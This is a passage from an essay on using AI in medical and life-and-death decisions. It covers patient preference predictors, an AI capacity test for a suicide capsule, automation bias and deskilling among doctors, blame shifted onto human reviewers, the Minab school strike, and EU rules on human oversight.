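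Testing a predictor on real patients is even harder. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project that uses patient data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital, and aims to predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time. Its researcher can check a prediction only if the patient recovers enough to confirm it. Families most need help with patients who never recover, and those patients may well have wanted different things from the ones who do. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" towards ever more personal predictors, yet 18 years after the first proposal no hospital was using one in ordinary care.

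### Whether a forecast can stand in for a choice

Supporters of predictors say that respecting a patient means following her values, and that relatives often substitute their own. They also want to spare families the burden of deciding. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* summarises a review of 40 studies in which at least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt about their decisions. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped. Knowing which choice fitted the patient's wishes was what most often eased the burden.

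A probability isn't quite that kind of knowledge. A prediction that her husband was 80 per cent likely to refuse further treatment might reassure a widow who followed it, but one who went against it because she was sure he would have wanted another month could spend years wondering whether the prediction was right.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Surrogates generally thought that they should determine how to make the decision, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care. That fear seems reasonable after what happened with insurers' predictions of nursing-home stays.

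Critics mainly object that predicting a patient's choice is different from making it. A husband may know exactly how his wife will vote, but he can't vote for her. The critics are right that no level of accuracy would entitle a program to decide. The forecast could still be useful, because someone has to decide for the patient and needs evidence of what she wanted.

A better objection is that the patient may have no wish to predict. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) distinguishes surrogates who report a patient's wishes from surrogates who make a genuine decision. If a woman repeatedly told her daughter that she never wanted a feeding tube, the daughter is reporting, and a program could do the same if the woman had said so in emails it could read. But many people have never thought about the situation they end up in. A model will still produce a number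 for them, and it will look the same as one based on a settled conviction.

Care ethicists would say that in those cases, deciding is itself part of caring for someone. The daughter sits with her mother, sees that she flinches when nurses move her, talks to her brother and takes responsibility for what happens next. Lamanna and Byrne make a similar point about patients themselves. They think that making a decision affirms a person's autonomy, and that routinely handing it over to an algorithm would be dehumanizing. The care ethicists' argument is weaker when the daughter is exhausted or hasn't visited for ten years, and it doesn't help a patient who has no family. For that patient, the alternative to a predictor is often a doctor who has only just met her, and Shalowitz and colleagues cite studies in which doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than relatives did.

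The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should be designed to identify the choice a patient would make or the one that best fits the patient's values. The question is difficult for both camps. A man terrified of needles, for example, might refuse an injection he needs to live long enough to see his grandchildren grow up. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that the predictor should follow the deeper values. But the tests all measure agreement with what people say they would choose, so a high score wouldn't show that a predictor's answers fit those values. Someone also has to decide which of the man's refusals came from fear and which from conviction, and his family might well dispute that judgement.

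In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and her colleagues worry that families making an agonising choice may find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the predictor, unless the patient had asked for it. They add that a disagreement with the predictor could reveal whether a relative was really thinking about money or their own grief. It might, but a son who has to defend himself against a computer's prediction at his mother's bedside may not feel cared for.

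A family could use a prediction without obeying it. Suppose a wife and a program are each right about a patient's wishes 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and when they agree they will be right about 84 per cent of the time. When they disagree, each is right only half the time. Agreement should therefore reassure her, while disagreement is a reason to keep talking and perhaps to continue treatment meanwhile. In practice their mistakes are probably related, since both may rely on the same obvious facts, so agreement would raise the chance of being right by less than this.

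Earp and colleagues describe a function that may be more useful than prediction. When asked why John would not want life support, the program might cite a 1990 email to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family can read the email, check that it exists, since language models can invent things, and remember what else was happening in John's life that year. Weighing something he said seems much closer to listening to him than relying on a percentage does.

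### Planning ahead with an AI representative

The problem would largely disappear if people recorded their wishes in time. Most don't, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment fit patients' goals better. Some critics would still rather spend money on planning than on predictors. As a compromise, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a program could draft a person's advance directive while she is well, and she could correct it. If she reads the draft carefully, she will have made a choice, which removes the strongest objection.

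*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) draws on research in which people tried prototypes of AI agents that would represent them in future medical decisions. Participants were less concerned with technical accuracy than with how the agent would affect their relationships. They asked whether it would make *their* decision or the *right* decision. If an agent seemed to improve on what they had said, they saw it as an authority, even if it had no formal power.

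Sim and Choo describe three dimensions along which AI changes care relationships. Authority is who appears to control the decision. Temporality is when the AI speaks, and for whom. Visibility is how prominent it is in the conversation, which can range from a background aid, answering when asked, to something like another family member. They recommend making the AI's role and limits clear to everyone and keeping clear who is accountable for the result.

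Earp and colleagues, who support digital twins, see a twin's ability to adapt to new circumstances as an advantage over an advance directive, which goes out of date. Sim and Choo's participants instead valued stability and preferred agents with a clearly defined scope, so that a later reinterpretation of their wishes would be less likely to complicate the surrogate's decision. Suppose a woman says at 60 that she would refuse antibiotics if she had severe dementia. At 75 she has it, gets pneumonia, and seems to enjoy her days. If a twin infers that she would now accept treatment, following that inference may be wiser than following her directive, or it may override her decision.

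The patient is better off if the program shows her family both her recorded words and the reasons for doubting them, and leaves the family to decide with her doctor. Her present enjoyment should also count in its own right, as Tronto's last phase of care would suggest, and the people who spend time with her can judge it best. Sim and Choo wrote their paper as a workshop provocation, and nobody has yet observed a family using such an agent in a real crisis, so the paper's claims about how families would react are still guesses.

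### What the law asks of someone who wants to die

When a patient can speak, the question is instead whether she has the mental capacity to choose death, which is usually required where assisted dying is legal. Lamanna and Byrne give the definition of capacity that doctors broadly accept: she must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her, reason about the options and communicate a decision. The decision does not have to be a good one.

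England and Wales use a similar test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which requires that a person can understand, retain and weigh the information and communicate a choice. An assisted-dying bill that came before Parliament in 2026 refers directly to that Act. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) explains that the bill therefore adopts the Act's "support principle", under which nobody may treat a person as incapable before taking all practicable steps to help them decide. An assessor must therefore do more than ask questions and mark the answers. For a man with a learning disability, that could mean using pictures, choosing a better time of day or bringing in somebody he trusts.

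The capacity test is hard to apply. Beale, Lee-Davey and colleagues, in *Mental capacity in practice part 1*, say that significant problems remain in understanding and implementing the Act more than 15 years after it came into force. Lamanna and Byrne cite a study in which health professionals failed to identify incapacity in 42 per cent of cases. Any defence of human assessors has to take these failings into account.

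### The capsule and the avatar

Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor who campaigns for a right to die, thinks software should replace psychiatrists in assessing a person's capacity to choose death. He invented Sarco, a capsule in which a person can end their own life by pressing a button. *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (proto.life, 2022) describes a planned online questionnaire that would give successful applicants a code to activate the capsule. By January 2026, an avatar had replaced the questionnaire in his plan. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the avatar would talk with the person and judge their capacity. If they passed, the capsule would switch on for 24 hours, after which they would have to retake the test.

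This test has not been used to approve anyone's death. The only person to have used Sarco, a 64-year-old American woman who died in Switzerland in September 2024, had reportedly seen a Dutch psychiatrist first (Gizmodo, *Controversial Swiss Suicide Pod Gets an AI-Powered Mental Fitness Upgrade*). Nitschke has said the AI part wasn't working at the time. Swiss police arrested several people and seized the capsule, and the authorities later said it was incompatible with Swiss law. *Staatsanwaltschaft darf Dokumente von Anwalt zu Sarco-Kapsel sichten* (Fehlmann, 2026) reports that in June 2026 prosecutors gained access to documents from a law firm that had advised the organisation behind the death, so the investigation was still open. Nitschke says early versions of the software work but nobody has independently validated them. For now, he hopes to use it alongside psychiatrists' assessments.

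Assisted-dying laws tend to restrict such software indirectly, by specifying who must assess the patient. Oregon requires two doctors to agree that the patient is capable and acting voluntarily. Canada requires two independent doctors or nurse practitioners to confirm that the patient is eligible, which includes having requested death without external pressure. An avatar can't replace either assessor, but these requirements don't specify how far an assessor may rely on one. Switzerland has no detailed national procedure of this kind, and its criminal code punishes assisting a suicide only if the motive is selfish. That leaves more room for an experiment like Nitschke's.

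Markou and Hands (2020), in *Capacitas Ex Machina*, ask whether computerised capacity assessment should be a "red line" for AI. Nitschke's avatar decides who gets the button, although, as Nitschke could point out, it doesn't decide whether anyone dies, because the person still has to press the button. In the terms used earlier for medical systems, the avatar would decide without override, and a mistaken pass could be fatal within a day.

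### Whether software could detect pressure

A person can have the capacity to choose death and still be under pressure to choose it. Imagine an 82-year-old widow with advanced cancer whose son keeps mentioning what her care costs. She understands her illness, weighs her options and explains calmly that she doesn't want to be a burden. She would pass even a perfect test of capacity. To learn about her son's remarks, an assessor would have to see her alone, ask what has changed in recent months and perhaps call her visiting nurse.

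Software could do some of this. It could ask everyone the same questions about money and family, talk to her on several days and check whether she used the same phrases each time. She might also tell a machine things she would be ashamed to tell a doctor. But it can't rule out that her son is sitting just outside the camera's view, and he could help her practise until she passed. Nobody has shown that the Sarco avatar can detect such pressure. Human assessors miss it too, particularly if they meet her only once, so a fair study would compare tests with and without software on cases where investigators later established the truth. Those cases will be scarce because the person assessed, who is the best witness, has often died.

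Nitschke is working on a capsule for two people to die in together, and Futurism reports that he arrived at the AI test while designing it. Both partners may sincerely want this, or one may be unable to say no to the other. The 24-hour limit protects people whose capacity comes and goes, but it could also put pressure on someone who hesitates at hour 20 and knows that waiting means having to pass the test again. An assessor who cared about that person would want to hear about the hesitation.

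Care ethicists hold that people make choices with help and pressure from others. When someone is deciding whether to die, both may come from the same son. Some pressure comes from no particular person. A woman who has waited a year for help with washing may ask to die partly because she can't stand being dirty. Her reasoning is sound and no one has coerced her. A good assessor who learned this would try to get her the help and then ask again whether she wants to die. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" doesn't prompt this follow-up.

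### The complaint about gatekeepers

Nitschke thinks that psychiatrists shouldn't give or refuse permission to die. "It should be your decision if you're of sound mind," he told Farrant. He also says their verdicts are inconsistent, joking that a patient who sees three psychiatrists "gets four different answers". Care ethicists can't dismiss this, since paternalism is one of the two dangers Tronto warns about. An adult with capacity may refuse a ventilator for reasons her doctor finds foolish, and the law starts by presuming that she has capacity. It is fair to ask why a woman who wants help to die should have to prove her capacity to a stranger.

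One answer is that other people take part in an assisted death, and they need grounds for believing that she means it. But Nitschke's bigger difficulty is that an avatar is a gatekeeper too. If it is wrong for anyone to judge whether a person may die, replacing the psychiatrist with a program doesn't help, because applicants can still be refused. If the trouble is only that psychiatrists are biased or inconsistent, someone has to show that the program's assessments are better. Consistency isn't enough, because a program could give each applicant the same result on every attempt and still be wrong about everyone with a certain kind of depression.

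Refused applicants would probably have less recourse, too. Someone a psychiatrist turns down can ask why, argue and see somebody else. Angela Müller of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch told Euronews in 2021 that such systems would be a "black box" and would undermine autonomy rather than enhance it. Nitschke accepts that AI assessments have shown bias and says he will do what he can to remove it. He also says he hasn't found a single psychiatrist who likes the idea. Psychiatrists have a stake in the matter, but they also know how often a wish to die changes after treatment for the depression or pain behind it.

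The complaint identifies a real problem with human gatekeeping. A person who knows that the assessor can refuse her has a reason to hide her doubts, which are what a caring listener would most want to hear. Having different people listen and assess could help, because she could talk freely to somebody who has no say in the outcome. Software might also have a limited place in the assessment, if researchers first compared it with a panel of experienced assessors on decisions about ordinary treatment, where mistakes are easier to correct. If it did well, it could prompt a second human assessment when it detected something the first assessor had missed. A false alarm would make the woman wait and go through another conversation. The delay would be a burden for someone in pain, so the second assessor would need to come quickly.

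## Checking that human review is real

Laws and hospital policies usually address worries about a machine's decisions by requiring a human to approve each decision. This protects a patient only if the human would notice a wrong result and could change it. Many reviewers who have the power to change a result are unlikely to notice that it is wrong. Australia's home-care assessors may well notice, but they have no power to replace the result.

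### When doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent did.

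The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions given to half the doctors. These doctors listed the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the other three. The course clearly wasn't enough, but since every doctor had taken it, the trial doesn't show that it was useless.

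A missing alert can mislead people too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten experienced readers from the NHS breast-screening programme to examine 60 sets of mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with AI. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with AI. But of the images that the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI, compared with 21 per cent alone.

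The AI was wrong about 28 of those 60 cases, far more often than it would be in a clinic. With realistic error rates, readers and AI can do well together. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, also found that AI improved performance overall, with automation bias at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

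Doctors are susceptible to wrong advice, though nobody has a good estimate of how often it harms patients in ordinary care. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. A second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion may therefore add little.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the machine's reasoning, a popular remedy, doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors worked through six cases with three planted errors. Those who saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer scored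 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three other language models produced the ratings, so this safeguard would miss any error that all four models shared.

### Skills that fade without use

A reviewer must also be able to do the job without the machine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

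Later work is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no better or worse than at the start.

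Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much, since they gained nothing from it even while they had it. The Polish conditions are more relevant to judging human review, because a reviewer works with the machine every day and has to manage without it only when it is wrong.

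Moral skill may fade in the same way, which Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. In "Carebots and Caregivers" (2011) and later work, Vallor argues that people learn to care well by looking after others. Someone who sits with a frightened parent night after night becomes more patient and better at telling fear from pain, and a carer who leaves this to a machine loses the practice. Vallor also accepts that exhaustion can destroy a carer's compassion, so a machine that lets the carer rest may help preserve it.

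The colonoscopy studies can't confirm this worry, because patience is much harder to measure than the number of polyps found. But they make one version of it more concrete. A doctor who begins every conversation about life support with a predicted percentage gets less practice at finding out what the patient wanted, and may not be ready to do it when the percentage is wrong.

### The person who takes the blame

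Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who is blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Kimani cites a study by Elish and Tim Hwang of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. It found that blame kept falling on the nearest human even as people came to share control with the machine.

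In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, relying on one bored person to stay alert for hours.

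Doctors may soon be in a similar position. Sánchez points out that a doctor could be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

In care ethics, this is a failure of responsibility, the second of Tronto's phases of care. Naming a reviewer who answers for a decision is useful when she had a real chance to change it. If she didn't, naming her mainly protects the people who chose the software and set her workload, and the patient's family may never learn who those people were.

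### Too little time to look

Suppose a reviewer has to approve 200 results in an eight-hour day. If she never takes a break, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can do 48 in a day, and her employer needs five reviewers to cover the work.

She could spend one minute on each of 180 simple cases and 15 minutes on each of the other 20. This is sensible if she knows which 20 need the extra time. If the software picks them, she will spend only a minute on any serious mistake it has sorted into the simple pile.

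The best-known example of bulk review involved even less time. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared the diagnosis with a list of tests Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month, which is under 11 seconds a claim even if the doctor did nothing else for 22 eight-hour days.

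Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it covered common, low-cost tests that patients had already had. The points about the tests matter because nobody went without one as a direct result, though some patients got a bill. Whether the program counts as AI matters less, because a fixed list determined the outcome and the doctors' signatures made it look like a medical judgement.

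### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should attack a target and with what weapons.

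That day a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder reports an estimate of 120 children killed, and a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all.

According to the Associated Press (2026), at least one American missile hit the school in Minab, and the military had evidence of this almost immediately. Several accounts trace the mistake to old information. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the intelligence record had not been updated. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted the changes years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's computer systems didn't share information with one another.

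The AI's part in the Minab strike is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. Accounts also differ on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was used with Maven. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says it doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of this, but it was still unpublished on 23 October. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that an initial report was ready in April and that Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held on to it.

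The pace also doesn't show whether the human review was real. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at the same time, and planners may have examined some of them long before the war. If 20 people shared the work, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. If so, the missile hit the school even though the strike met the usual demand for human control. Semafor reports that someone who checked the target against the old record would hardly have suspected a mistake, although comparing old and new satellite photographs would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance. More time with the old record might have changed nothing, because the reviewer needed a recent photograph.

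Software might have helped with that. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That seems a reasonable use, though the benefit could be lost if a commander then approves even more targets per day.

Elish's idea applies here whether the blame falls on "the AI" or on "humans". Blaming the AI would spare the commanders who set the pace and the officials who let the record go out of date, and blaming humans could spare them too if only whoever approved that one target is held responsible.

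### What an override rate can't show

Sánchez warns that a low override rate, which organisations often cite as proof that their software works, may instead mean that reviewers accept everything. Imagine two hospitals whose reviewers each check 1,000 results and never overrule a correct one.

| | Good program, careful reviewer | Poor program, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 20 | 200 |
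| Share of wrong results that the reviewer catches | 90% | 9% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong results that get through | 2 | 182 |

Both hospitals report an override rate of 1.8 per cent, but one of them lets through 91 times as many mistakes.

Planted errors would tell them apart. Each hospital could slip 50 altered results into the reviewer's queue, such as a score that belongs to a different patient. The careful reviewer would catch about 45 of them and the idle one four or five. With 50 tests, chance could shift either figure by several cases, but it could hardly make these two reviewers look alike. The hospital can then also estimate how many real mistakes the program makes:

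wrong results ≈ overrides ÷ share of planted errors caught

This gives 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 for the first program and 18 ÷ 0.09 = 200 for the second.

Airports already run similar tests, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital would need to intercept each altered result before anyone acted on it, and tell staff that such tests take place. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer may spot an absurd score and still miss a plausible one. If managers punish individuals for every miss, reviewers will start to overrule good results to be safe. The tests work better as a check on workload. If a reviewer catches nine in ten planted errors at 40 cases a day but only three in ten at 200, her employer can tell that 200 is too many.

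### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent, but she can then still give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

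Under regulators' guidance, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an organisation merely adds a clerk who approves everything. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when they decide whether to offer a contract. A hospital whose doctors almost always follow a triage score might face the same argument.

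The AI Act's rules on human oversight presuppose that a human is present and are meant to ensure that she can do the job. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that decide who qualifies for public benefits, those that triage emergency patients, and most medical devices that use AI. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have covered Maven even in Europe.

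These oversight duties are not yet in force. Sánchez reports that an amendment in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, patients in Europe rely on the data-protection rule and any protections their own country adds.

Sánchez also complains that such laws treat oversight as a procedure, which someone can satisfy by countersigning a recommendation unread. This is a little harsh on the AI Act, which requires more than a signature. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so an inspector will have trouble proving that a review is a formality. Records of how many planted errors reviewers caught would give the inspector some evidence.

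### Conditions for a real review

The failures above suggest six conditions, each of which an outsider could check.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Time | Compare the minutes available per case with the time a careful reading takes |
| Evidence beyond the score | See whether the reviewer gets facts that the program did not use, and whether they are up to date |
| Contact with the person | Find out whether the reviewer, or someone she can question, has met the person |
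| Power to override without penalty | Ask what happened to the staff who overrode most often last year |
| Reasons | Read a sample of notes and look for facts about the particular person |
| Appeal | Count how many people used it, and whether the answer came in time to help them |

The order of work also matters. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and to write one line whenever the two disagree, so that after a year the department knows where the tool fails on its own patients. Reviewers should also give reasons when they agree, so that agreeing isn't less work than disagreeing.

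Not every decision needs all six conditions. Meeting a woman adds little to reading her mammogram, but meeting a frail applicant may be the only way to discover that she won't move without her dog. The target of a military attack can't appeal, which is a reason to apply the other conditions more strictly. Time and the power to override seem necessary in every case, because the other conditions are of no use without them.

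An appeal can't make up for a missing review, because it puts the work on the person who is ill and few people use it. But it does catch mistakes that the reviewer shares with the machine, if someone new makes the second decision.

### When a human makes the decision worse

Making sure that humans really review the machine's decisions might be a mistake if the machine does better alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. GPT-4 is old by today's standards, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial from this year in which doctors working with AI again showed no clear advantage over AI alone.

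Some arithmetic shows how review can do harm. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right results that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

As a program becomes more accurate, a reviewer has to be more careful about overruling it. If the program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of those, she corrects more errors than she introduces as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the right results. If the program's error rate falls to 1 per cent and she still corrects 60 per cent of the errors, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent.

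The objection holds for some tasks. Sánchez describes an automated system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each image. In a trial with 900 people, the system detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the people without the disease. Where specialists are scarce, reviewing every image could mean screening fewer people. It would be better to check a sample and have someone ready to explain a result to the patient.

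The objection is much weaker where the reviewer can learn something the machine has no access to. Goh and colleagues gave the doctors and GPT-4 the same written case, so the doctors had no patient to talk to. An assessor who hears that an applicant's son is about to go into hospital adds information, so the comparison with GPT-4 provides little evidence about her. An organisation can find out which situation it is in by recording what the program proposed, what the reviewer changed and how the patient did, and then calculating *c* and *w* for its own staff.

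The total number of mistakes also doesn't show which ones matter most. When a program recommends withdrawing life support, a hospital could let any doctor or nurse on the ward delay the withdrawal, but let nobody withdraw it sooner on a hunch. Staff would then make more of the mistakes that they can still correct, though some patients would spend unwanted extra days on a ventilator. If another patient is waiting for the ventilator, that patient could die during the delay, so the hospital needs to limit how long a delay may last.

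Someone who believes that no machine should decide a person's death will want a human involved even if that makes the decisions less accurate. That belief doesn't justify relying on a reviewer who has 1.2 seconds per case, because she isn't making the decision.
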